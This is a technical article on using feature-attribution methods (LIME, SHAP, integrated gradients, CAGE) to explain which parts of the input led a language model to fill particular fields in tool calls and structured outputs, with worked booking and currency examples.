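# Explaining the fields a language model fills in with LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

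## Slot filling and the idea of scoring the input

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Each divides the input into parts called features, such as words or sentences, and gives every feature an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to the output.

Language models now write many values that programs act on directly, such as the date in a calendar entry or the amount in a payment. Each value goes in a named slot, or field. When a value is wrong, the person fixing it will want to know which part of the input led to it, and attribution scores are one way to find out.

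A booking assistant receives the request "Move my Thursday booking to Friday" and writes day = "Friday". Here "day" is the slot and "Friday" is the slot value. To explain this value, a human reader would point to the last word of the request, and perhaps to the word "to", which marks Friday as the new day. The model may have relied on the same words or on something else in its input, such as the instructions that came with the request, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

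### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, or prefix, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prefix "So long and thanks for", after which a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the model picks "all", that word joins the prefix, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and once "Charles" is in the prefix, "Darwin" is likely to follow.

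The probability of a complete output is therefore a product. Write x for the input and y₁, …, yₙ for the tokens of the output:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the input and everything the model has already written. The product can also start partway through the text. *L²M* (2025), a paper on long-context language models, gives it in that form, as the probability of a continuation given a prefix. This form suits slots because the text before the value can be held fixed as the prefix, so that only the factors for the value's own tokens are multiplied. If "Friday" takes two tokens, "Fri" and "day", and the model gives "Fri" a probability of 0.90 and "day" a probability of 0.99 once "Fri" is in place, the value has a probability of 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891.

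Diffusion language models refine many positions in parallel instead of writing from left to right, but even *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes left-to-right models as the backbone of generative AI.

### From labelled words to tool calls

Slots are much older than these models. Jurafsky and Martin trace them to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning system that used frames, which are collections of slots that can each take a set of possible values. Travel remained a common subject. *The ATIS Spoken Language Systems Pilot Corpus* (Hemphill, Godfrey and Doddington, 1990) reports on 1,041 spoken requests from people planning air trips. The system looked automatic to them, but two people in another room typed up the requests and looked up the answers.

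The original corpus paired each request with a database query. Later versions put a label on every word, and for years slot filling mostly meant predicting those labels. *Joint Online Spoken Language Understanding and Language Modeling with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reproduces a request to show flights from Seattle to San Diego tomorrow. "Seattle" is labeled as the place of departure, "San Diego" as the destination and "tomorrow" as the date. The other words are labeled "O", for outside any slot. *Recent Neural Methods on Slot Filling and Intent Classification* (Louvan and Magnini, 2020) surveys the neural systems built on this scheme.

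Labelling had a convenient side effect. A slot value was a stretch of the input with a label on it, so anyone could see where it came from. (Why the model had chosen that label was another matter: only "from" and "to" tell the two cities apart.)

In longer conversations the link is looser. A customer may give a price range in one message and a cuisine three messages later, so the system has to keep a running record of what the customer wants, a task called dialogue state tracking. In an example from *Scalable Neural Dialogue State Tracking* (Balaraman and Magnini, 2019), a customer wants a moderately priced restaurant in the west of town, and the record becomes price range = moderate, area = west. Their tracker computes a probability for each value on a fixed list, so "moderate" can fill the slot even though the customer wrote "moderately". The drawback, as Louvan and Magnini point out, is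 that someone has to define every possible slot-value pair in advance.

A generative model has no such list, since it can write any value. *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats each domain, such as hotels, as a function that a program could run, and the domain's slots as the function's arguments. In one of its dialogues, a user asks about a hotel called Archway House and then wants to book it for 4 nights on Friday for 4 people. The resulting call has five arguments: the hotel's name, area = "north", people = "4", day = "friday" and stay = "4". Only the last three values come from the latest message. The name comes from an earlier message, and "north" comes from the assistant's reply about where the hotel is. The two 4s are the same text, and only the words next to them in the request, "nights" and "people",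 show which is which. A patient reader can work out where each value came from by going back through the dialogue, but the call doesn't record it.

Hacioglu, K E and Stolcke (2025), in *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, apply the generative approach to speech, including slot labels that were not in the model's training data. Much slot filling is now called JSON extraction or tool calling. In JSON extraction, a model takes a document and returns its contents as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. In a tool call, the model fills in the arguments of an operation that other software carries out. In both cases, a schema specifies which fields may appear and what type of value each one takes.

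A model writes the fields of a schema in order, so a later value can depend on an earlier one even though the schema makes them look separate. *SchemaFill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence by making a model fill each slot of a tool call without seeing the values in the others. Among 200 responses with at least eight arguments, the share that had departed from the model's normal output rose from 3.0% after the first slot to 49.5% after the eighth.

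### Why one field matters

Software that receives a structured output can easily check its form, such as whether the JSON parses or a required field is missing. But a wrong value can pass all of these checks. If the booking assistant writes day = "Thursday", the call is valid but leaves the booking on its original day.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extraction from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. One output was valid JSON with the right types, but it listed a person's occupations as "American country music artist" and "composer" when the source supports only "country music artist" and "composer". On ordinary text, the best model got 83.0% of values exactly right. By the benchmark's weighted averages, GPT-5.4, which came first overall, matched the schema 99.3% of the time and got 79.8% of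 values right, but only 46.9% of its outputs were entirely correct. Part of the gap comes from strict marking, which gives no credit for "United States" where the answer key has "American". With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's score on values rises to 86.9%.

The split between form and content is even sharper in tool calls. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited seven frontier models and found that only 2.1% of their failed calls broke the schema, while the rest were well formed but had wrong values. They call the audit preliminary, but it suggests that constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema, could prevent only about one in fifty of these failures.

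In their main tests, Yu and colleagues count a call as correct only if every field matches. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.7 filled 33.4% of calls correctly on NESTFUL, a benchmark of nested API calls, when the prompt contained no worked examples. Newer models may well do better, but the causes that Yu and colleagues identify are ordinary. The right value may belong several levels deep in a nested object, or one field may be required only when another has a certain value. Often the model has to copy an identifier from the result of an earlier call, which can contain dozens of fields, and it picks the wrong one. Attribution suits that last error because the scores could in principle show which field the model drew on.

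Dialogue researchers use a similarly strict measure called joint goal accuracy. Under the definition in *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026), a turn is correct only if the whole recorded state matches. In the 2024 tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 85 out of 100 on individual hotel slots (by F1, which penalises both missing and wrong values) and 45 on complete hotel states.

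### Scoring the input

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, give a general definition of feature attribution. For an input with features x₁, …, xₙ and a model output f(x), the method assigns each feature a score R(xᵢ) for its contribution to that output. The explanation is local because it concerns one output for one input.

The simplest way to get such scores is leave-one-out: delete one feature and see how far the probability of the output falls. Suppose the model gives day = "Friday" a probability of 0.90 on the complete booking request. With invented figures, the scores might look like this:

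| Word removed | Probability of "Friday" without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| my | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| booking | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| to | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Friday | 0.15 | 0.75 |

"Thursday" has a negative score because its presence made "Friday" slightly less likely. Zhao and colleagues note two weaknesses of the approach. It treats words as if they acted independently, and deleting words tends to produce text unlike what the model normally sees, such as the incomplete request "Move my Thursday booking to".

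Global explanations and attention maps are also called explanations. A global explanation describes how a model works in general, for instance that it usually takes the last weekday in a request as the new date. Scores for one request cannot establish that. Attention maps come from inside the network and show how heavily the model draws on other tokens when it processes each token. Zhao and colleagues put them in a separate category and report an extensive debate over whether they are suitable as explanations.

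A citation points to a passage that supports the value. This helps a reader check whether "Friday" is correct, but the model may have taken the value from somewhere else. One can also ask the model for its reasons, but its answer is more generated text and may not describe the computation that filled the slot.

Yu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether a value would be right, using the model's internal state just before it writes the value. The classifier achieved an AUC of 0.986, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It flags likely errors very well, but it does not point to any part of the input.

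### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if it looks convincing to people. In the booking example, an explanation could be one without the other. Suppose the model also reads a description of the booking tool, which gives "Friday" as a sample value for the day slot, and simply copies the sample. It would have written "Friday" even if the customer had wanted Saturday. An explanation that highlights the last word of the request would then convince almost anyone, even though the model didn't rely on that word. The faithful explanation would highlight the tool description, but it would look like a fault in the method.

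The output is correct in this case, so nobody has much reason to check further. Changing "Friday" to "Saturday" in the request would immediately reveal the copying, but showing the explanation to a panel of readers would not, because their approval measures only how plausible the explanation seems.

People who use these methods want explanations to be both simple and faithful to the model's reasoning. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experts from industry and universities in 2023 and 2024, who named both qualities when asked what makes an explanation useful.

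### The three methods

LIME removes random groups of words from the input, records how the output's probability changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the scores. SHAP treats the words as players in a cooperative game and scores each word by its average effect on the output when it is added to different sets of the other words. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, which is a reference input that stands for missing information. It moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and adds up how sensitive the output is to each token at each step.

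All three methods are in regular use. Eight of the 15 experts whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed had used SHAP-based methods, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. Eleven found the methods they used insufficient for their goals. The sample is small, and most of the uses the experts described were classification, such as detecting hate speech. A classifier has a fixed set of labels and a probability for each, so there is an obvious number to explain. A model that fills a slot can write any text, often several tokens long, so someone has to choose a number to represent that text before applying any of the three methods.

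## Turning a generated field into a number

The target score is the number that represents a generated value in an explanation. The usual way to compute it is fixed-output scoring. The model first fills in the field as normal, for example with day = "Friday". A program then changes the input, say by deleting "to", and places the original output after it instead of having the model generate a new one. The program reads off the probability that the model now gives to "Friday". This method leaves several choices open, and they can change which words rank highest.

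### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary before it computes any probabilities. If z is the logit of a token, then for token y:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}, \qquad \log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The logit of "Friday" doesn't measure how "Friday" compares with the alternatives. A word in the request could raise that logit and still make "Friday" less likely by raising the logit of "Thursday" more.

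Probability and log-probability both take competing outputs into account, but they measure change differently. Rises from 0.01 to 0.10 and from 0.80 to 0.89 are equal in probability, but in log-probability (using natural logarithms) the first is 2.30 and the second is 0.11. Log-probability is convenient for long values because the tokens' log-probabilities can be summed, but it also magnifies changes among outputs that the model would almost never produce.

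The SHAP software library uses log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which behave much like log-probabilities when p is small. Its example *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* scores the sentence "They love their vodka!" after the input "I know many people who are Russian." For the token "vodka", "Russian" gets +2.648, far more than any other word. The complete input raises the probability of "vodka" from about 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 1,000, a change that would look negligible on the probability scale.

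*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how much the choice of score matters. It applied integrated gradients to answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, gave to 120 short questions, changing only the score. It then compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
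|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because a logarithm never changes which of two probabilities is larger, and leave-one-out would rank the words identically under both scores. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because it adds up sensitivities at many points between the baseline and the real input. At each point, the sensitivity of the probability equals the sensitivity of the log-probability multiplied by the probability itself, so points where the answer is already likely count for more when the score is the probability. LIME and SHAP also combine many measurements, so the choice of score can reorder their rankings too, though Nguyen tested only integrated gradients, and on free-text answers rather than fields.

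### One token or the whole value

*TextGenSHAP* (2023), a paper on explaining generated text, observes that many works explain only the first token of the output. This does little harm when "Friday" is split into "Fri" and "day", because "day" is nearly certain after "Fri". It fails when a date such as "2026-12-11" has the wrong day of the month, because the first token might be "2026" and the explanation would then cover only the year, which is correct.

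The alternative is to score the whole value by its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this sum. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the number of tokens. For a single field, the division changes nothing important because it shrinks every score by the same factor. It does affect comparisons between fields of different lengths, such as a one-token field and a ten-token address.

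Evidence from a different task, predicting which tool calls are wrong, favours the sum. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, made these predictions from token probabilities. On a mixture of tasks, the sum separated right from wrong calls with a mean AUC of 0.76 across eight models, compared with 0.71 for the average and 0.72 for the least certain token alone. The mean token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on ordinary questions, so most tokens in a call were nearly certain and only a few were uncertain. The least certain token would also be an awkward target for attribution, because removing a word from the input may change which token is least certain.

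The target should usually include the closing quotation mark or comma that ends the value, because the probability of "12" alone includes the probability of going on to write "120" or "1299". The score also drops if deleting a word makes the model switch from "Friday" to "friday", even though the booking is the same. When there are only a few acceptable spellings, adding up their probabilities avoids this.

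### One value rather than another

Someone correcting a booking seldom wonders why the model wrote "Friday" rather than any other token in its vocabulary. The real question is why it wrote "Friday" and not "Thursday". A contrastive target puts this comparison into the score:

$$f(x) = \log P(\text{“Friday”} \mid x) - \log P(\text{“Thursday”} \mid x)$$

For single-token values this is simply the difference between the two logits, because the term for the rest of the vocabulary cancels.

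Suppose the complete request gives "Friday" a probability of 0.90 and "Thursday" 0.08. Without "booking" the probabilities are 0.87 and 0.077, and without "to" they are 0.80 and 0.16. "Friday" is about 11 times as likely as "Thursday" in the first two cases but only 5 times as likely in the third. Including "booking" therefore makes both days slightly more likely with almost no change in their ratio, while including "to" makes "Friday" more likely relative to "Thursday".

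*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied this idea to language models. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary explanation tends to highlight "from", which explains the "-ing" ending but not why the verb is "barking" rather than "walking". A contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" when it is compared with "walking".

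They also tested the method on sentence pairs in which a known word determines the correct grammatical form, such as "teenagers" requiring "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive scores generally picked out that word better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the word and the prediction. That is encouraging for fields, because the evidence for a value may be several messages back. But these were grammatical choices in free text, made by two models that are now old.

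Existing attribution methods are enough. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* subtracts the alternative token's attribution from the chosen token's. The same subtraction works for Shapley values (the scores that SHAP estimates) and for integrated gradients, as long as both runs use the same features and baseline.

Finding a fair alternative can be hard. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network, to study failures on realistic benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the output went wrong and a replacement that would put the model back on a correct course. They also required the model to clearly prefer the wrong token. They found such pairs in 40.7% of failures in mathematics but in only 17.0% on GAIA2, a benchmark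 of agent tasks with prompts averaging over 12,000 tokens. The choice is easier for a field when the correct value is known, since that value is the obvious alternative.

### Empty and missing fields

If the model writes day = null, the target can be the probability of "null". A better target is the log-probability of "null" minus that of the quotation mark that would open a value. The resulting scores are hard to interpret. A field is often empty because the input lacks something, and no method can score a word that isn't there. The highest scores may go to an instruction such as "use null if no day is mentioned", and negative scores may mark words that nearly led the model to fill the field.

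Some formats omit unused optional fields. After a value, the model writes either a comma and another field name or a closing bracket, and that choice determines whether it adds a field. Ye and colleagues show a call about a Rodin sculpture in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct added year = 1882, although the correct call had no year. The target has to cover the comma and the name "year" as well as the number, because an explanation of "1882" alone would not show why the model added the field.

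### When a grammar restricts the output

Many systems use constrained decoding, which also changes the probabilities of the tokens it permits. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the resulting probability of token z as

$$q(z) = \frac{p(z)}{\alpha} \quad \text{if } z \text{ is permitted, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where α, the feasible mass, is the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. If the schema permits only one token, such as the colon after a field name, then q = 1 whatever the input contains. Every feature gets a score of zero because there is nothing to explain. With the unrestricted probability p the scores would not be zero, but they would describe how strongly the input inclines the model towards JSON.

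The same problem can occur inside the value. Suppose the field accepts only weekdays, and the model gives "Friday" a probability of 0.45, "Thursday" 0.05 and other text, such as "the", 0.50. Renormalising over weekdays raises "Friday" to 0.90. If deleting an input word changes the original probabilities to 0.27, 0.03 and 0.70, the unrestricted probability of "Friday" falls by 0.18, but the renormalised one is still 0.90. The deleted word made a weekday more likely without affecting the choice of day. A contrastive target gives the same answer with or without renormalisation, because "Friday" is nine times as likely as "Thursday" in every case.

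Values of several tokens bring a further complication, because renormalising at each step is not the same as restricting the model to valid outputs. Take a room field that permits only A1, A2 and B:

| Value | Model's own probability | Restricted to the three values | Renormalised token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| A2 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

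B is the most probable of the valid rooms, but token-by-token masking favours "A" at the first step, before the low probability of "1" and "2" is taken into account. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the same distortion with 17 valid strings that are equally likely under a model, so each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking changes these probabilities. *GrammarRL* (2026) explains that the exact restricted distribution requires the total probability of all valid continuations, which is generally impractical to compute. With only seven weekdays, though, a program can compute the probability of each complete name and divide it by the sum of all seven.

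When the aim is to explain what a deployed system did, the target should be based on the token-by-token probabilities, because the system used them to choose the value. The restricted probabilities instead measure how probable the model makes each permitted value relative to the others.

Forced tokens still belong in the prefix, even though they have no scores. Reddy and colleagues give an example in which a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put the result straight into a JSON field. Under constrained decoding, it wrote "27", the value of the intermediate step 2x − 1, with a probability of 0.46. When the model first wrote a free draft, it assigned a probability close to 1 to the correct answer, "14". Scoring "27" without the forced opening, or with a draft that the original run never had, would therefore explain a different prediction.

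### Stating the question in full

Nguyen's proposal is to attach a specification of five parts to every set of attribution scores. The initials spell SCOPE. For the booking it might look like this:

| Part | What it specifies | Booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The quantity to explain | Log-probability, renormalised over weekdays |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | The text already written before the value |
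| Output | The part of the output to explain | The value "Friday" |
| Process | How the model generates the output | Left to right, with invalid tokens blocked |
| Eligible features | What can receive a score | The words of the customer's request |

The choice in the last row determines whether the explanation can reveal a copying error. If the model copied "Friday" from a sample value in the tool description, but only the customer's words can receive scores, the description will get no score however much it mattered. Conditioning raises a separate problem when an earlier field influenced the value, because holding that field fixed hides any effect the request had through it.

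Nguyen does not say which specification is best, since that depends on what someone wants to know. The practical benefit is that readers no longer mistake two explanations with different specifications for conflicting answers to the same question.

### Services that return only text

Fixed-output scoring needs the probabilities of a chosen output, but some commercial services return only text. The usual workaround is to let the model write a new output for each changed input and measure how closely it resembles the original output.

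Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several measures of resemblance. One compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. BERTScore makes a similar comparison token by token. BARTScore uses a second model to compute how probable the original output is, given the new one. A fourth measure estimates whether one text implies the other. On summaries and answers to questions, the rankings from log-probabilities clearly differed from the rest, and BERTScore's were the closest to them. The log-probability explanations also performed well whichever measure was used to judge them, so the researchers recommend log-probabilities where available. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more people considered the BERTScore explanations faithful, but such a survey can only show whether explanations seem plausible.

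The SHAP library offers a similar workaround, using a text-similarity model in place of the missing log-odds. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* runs both this text-only version and one with direct access to the model on a news article about Welsh rugby. For the first word of the summary, "New", direct access gives the highest score (1.057) to a passage about the chairman succeeding his predecessor. The text-only version gives its highest score (0.332) to a passage about three players joining a French club, which direct access split into two parts and scored −0.015 and 0.029.

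Resemblance is a poor measure for fields because a small change in the text can greatly change the meaning. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, 20% or 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit numbers, they did no better than guessing. The study tested retrieval rather than attribution, but it suggests that an embedding might barely change when a payment changes from 1,500 to 1,900. The word that caused the payment to change would then get a score near zero.

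A field allows a more direct comparison. A program can read the field from each new output and record 1 if the value is unchanged and 0 otherwise. Repeating each run 20 times, with random sampling switched on, gives a rough estimate of the probability in steps of 0.05. The drawback is that this requires many calls to the service.

### Captum and the SHAP library

Captum is an open-source explanation library for PyTorch. The user supplies a prompt, marks which parts of it count as features, and can also supply a target string. Captum's reference page, *LLM Attribution Classes*, lists the target's log-probability as the default score for methods that change the input, with probability as the alternative. If the user gives no target, the model generates one, limited by default to 25 tokens, which could cut off a tool call before the field being explained.

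According to the same page, LIME and Kernel SHAP (the version of SHAP that fits a linear model) return attribution only for the full target sequence. If the target is a complete call with five arguments, each word in the prompt gets one score for all five, and opposite effects can cancel. Miglani and colleagues give an example from free text, using a different sampling method that returns separate scores. Their prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, and the target lists his interests. "Palm Coast" scores 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, so a combined score would make the city seem almost irrelevant.

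A single field therefore needs its own target. The simplest way is to append everything the model wrote before the value, such as `{"day": "`, to the prompt as fixed text, and to use only the value and its closing quotation mark as the target. Captum's other methods, including integrated gradients, can return scores for each output token, and the user can add these up over the field's tokens.

The SHAP library also produces a separate set of scores for each output token, but these are in log-odds, so adding them up can give a large weight to small changes in nearly certain tokens. For example, if a word raises the probability of "Fri" from 0.50 to 0.90 and of "day" from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-odds rise by 2.20 and 2.31, even though the second change hardly affects the value. In log-probabilities, the increases are 0.59 and 0.01. Tool calls contain many nearly certain tokens, so log-probabilities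 are the safer choice for them. For fields with a short list of values that differ in their first token, SHAP has another wrapper that scores a chosen set of next tokens.

### Eight probabilities for one field

Once the target score is settled, the rest of the procedure needs only its value for different versions of the input. The booking request can be divided into three features: T is "Thursday", M is the pair "Move … to", and F is "Friday". The words "my" and "booking" always stay in. Three features give eight possible masks, and the table shows an invented probability of day = "Friday" for each. (These figures replace the earlier ones, so the complete request now gives 0.95.)

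| Features kept | Text the model reads | P(day = "Friday") |
|---|---|---|
| None | my booking | 0.10 |
| T | my Thursday booking | 0.00 |
| M | Move my booking to | 0.10 |
| F | my booking Friday | 0.90 |
| T, M | Move my Thursday booking to | 0.00 |
| T, F | my Thursday booking Friday | 0.40 |
| M, F | Move my booking to Friday | 0.90 |
| T, M, F | Move my Thursday booking to Friday | 0.95 |

The score here is plain probability, because two of the entries are zero and zero has no logarithm. The effect of "Thursday" depends on what else is in the request. When only "Friday" is present, adding "Thursday" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, since the request doesn't make clear which day is the new one. When "Move … to" is also present, adding "Thursday" raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95. "Move … to" makes no difference unless both days are in the request, in which case it adds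 0.55. Any method that gives each feature a single score has to combine these different effects.

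## Influence that passes through text already written

A word in the request can affect a later field directly, because the model still reads the request, and indirectly, through values the model has already written.

Suppose a customer asks for "a hotel in Paris for two nights". The model writes city = "Paris" and then currency = "EUR", with a probability of 0.98 for "EUR" (the figures here are invented). To measure how much the word "Paris" mattered for the currency, we could delete it from the request, keep the written city, and score "EUR" again. The probability falls only to 0.96, because the model's input still includes "Paris" in the city field.

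We could also delete the word and let the model write both fields again. The request no longer names a destination, so the model might write any of several cities:

| City the model writes | Probability of that city | P("EUR") after that city | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| New York | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.192 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.097 |

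The products add up to 0.30, which is the new probability of "EUR". Deleting "Paris" thus has an effect of 0.02 if the written city stays and 0.68 if the model writes it again. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. The first is the direct effect and the second is the total effect. If x is the complete request, x′ is the request without "Paris", and c runs over the possible cities, then:

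$$\text{direct} = P(\text{EUR} \mid x, \text{Paris}) - P(\text{EUR} \mid x', \text{Paris}) = 0.98 - 0.96 = 0.02$$

$$\text{total} = P(\text{EUR} \mid x) - \sum_c P(c \mid x')\,P(\text{EUR} \mid x', c) = 0.98 - 0.30 = 0.68$$

This assumes that the complete request makes city = "Paris" practically certain. The total effect shows how a different request would have changed the currency, while the direct effect shows whether the request still mattered once the city had been filled in.

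A third question is what helped the model predict "EUR" at that point, if the written city can receive a score too. Leave-one-out handles this badly because each copy of "Paris" looks unimportant while the other is still there. Removing only the written copy might lower the probability of "EUR" to 0.95, since the request still names the city, while removing both might lower it to 0.25.

Scoring the complete output solves part of the problem. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces prompt tokens with an end-of-text token, keeps the whole response, and divides the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens. In the Paris example, the probability of the two fields together falls from 0.98 to 0.20 × 0.96 = 0.192, a drop of 1.63 in log-probability. "Paris" now gets a large score, but 1.61 of the drop comes from the city and only 0.02 from the currency, so the score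 still doesn't connect the request to the currency. Liang and colleagues also point out that the model's internal representations of the response can change with the prompt while the text stays the same, so even the direct effect can include some influence that passes through the written city.

### When the kept text no longer fits

Without "Paris" in the request, the model would write city = "Paris" only one time in five. The direct effect therefore depends on a combination of request and prefix that the model would rarely produce. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, describes the same problem in a small mathematical model of an AI agent, where a tool call matches the retrieval result 90% of the time. If the retrieval result is changed but the tool call is kept, the agent would have made that call only one time in ten.

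Regenerating the text can also change a field by chance, because models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. In Mahale's example, a step with no influence on the outcome seemed to have an effect of −0.50, the same as the decisive retrieval, because every later step had been sampled again. Reusing the original run's random numbers reduced the irrelevant step's effect to zero. Where that isn't possible, a fair comparison needs many new outputs for both the original and the changed request.

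A word can be relevant even if its total effect is zero. In about a tenth of Mahale's runs, the retrieval had a direct effect of 0.25, but an opposite effect through the tool call cancelled it exactly.

### How much of the score goes to generated text

Nguyen also used the free-text answers from OLMoE-1B-7B to measure how attribution divides between the prompt and the generated prefix when both can receive scores. On average, the prefix received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the tokens that mark up the chat, mostly to the one that opens the text.

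Nguyen then repeated the measurement with the prefix held at its real values, so that only prompt tokens could receive scores. This also reordered the prompt tokens. Their new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and about half of the top five changed. In the first measurement, integrated gradients blanks out the prefix together with the prompt, so it measures the importance of each prompt token partly without text that the model actually had.

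The prefix's share of attribution probably grows as the output gets longer. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found that the original prompt dominates attribution for the early and middle tokens of a continuation, while the share of previously generated text rises steadily. This evidence also comes from free text, but it suggests that the last fields of a long tool call depend more on the earlier ones.

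Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating scores for the model's own text as evidence about the prompt. In Nguyen's example, someone is investigating an invented fact in a summary. The attribution map gives most of the score to the preceding words of the summary and little to the source document, so the investigator concludes that the source had nothing to do with the error. The preceding words did help to predict the next one, but they may themselves have come from the source. In the Paris example, if the city field received 80% of the score, a reader might conclude that the request hardly mattered, even though its total effect on the currency is 0.68. The mistake can also lead to the wrong repair, such as changing how the model generates text when the fault lay in a passage of the source.

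Nguyen addresses this by keeping the prefix fixed and scoring only the source document. This finds passages that directly influenced the output at the point of the error. It can miss a passage that skewed the output two sentences earlier, because that passage's influence passes through the fixed prefix. The direct effect of "Paris" is only 0.02 for the same reason.

### Following the score back to the prompt

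To include these indirect routes, Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, link the scores of all the generated parts. Their method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), works as follows:

1. Take each generated token or sentence in turn and use an existing attribution method to score everything before it, including earlier generated text.
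2. Set negative scores to zero, then divide the scores for each generated part by their sum so that they add up to 1.
3. Treat the results as a graph, with a weighted link from each earlier part to each later part.
4. For every path from a part of the prompt to the output, multiply the weights along the path, then add up the paths.

The Paris request might give these weights after the second step:

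| Generated field | "Paris" in the request | Rest of the request | Written city |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Currency | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Without the graph, "Paris" and the rest of the request look equally important for the currency, at 0.10 each. With it, "Paris" gets 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.82 and the rest gets 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18. If A is the matrix of weights, the general formula is

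$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where A contains the direct links, A² the paths through one intermediate part, A³ those through two, and so on. The sum ends because links only run forward in time. For an output of several parts, CAGE adds up their rows of Y and reports the columns that belong to the prompt.

The 0.82 is a share of the attribution, so it is not comparable with the total effect of 0.68. CAGE doesn't regenerate any text, so it doesn't check which currency the model would write after "London". It assumes that influence multiplies along a path, and this assumption can fail. Suppose the prompt also contains an instruction to write cities in capital letters. The instruction influences the city field, and the city field influences the currency, so CAGE gives the instruction a share of the currency's score, even though the currency depends on which city it is and not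 on the capital letters.

The second step also loses information. It drops words that made a value less likely, and it gives even a field that hardly depended on anything weights that sum to 1. Walker and Ewetz defend the step because negative weights flip signs along a path and unnormalised ones can grow out of control. Their ablation on 100 questions mostly supports them. With Qwen 3 8B and scores from replacing whole sentences, the error measure (lower is better) was 0.241 without a graph, 0.186 with the full method and 0.212 without the normalisation. When the scores combined attention with integrated gradients, however, dropping the normalisation reduced the error slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346.

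The main tests used free text, including a set of arithmetic word problems padded with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." Walker and Ewetz measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better than the same attribution methods without a graph in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The gain depended heavily on the underlying method. Averaged over the four models, coverage rose from 0.23 to 0.43 for sentence replacement, but only from 0.42 to 0.45 for integrated gradients.

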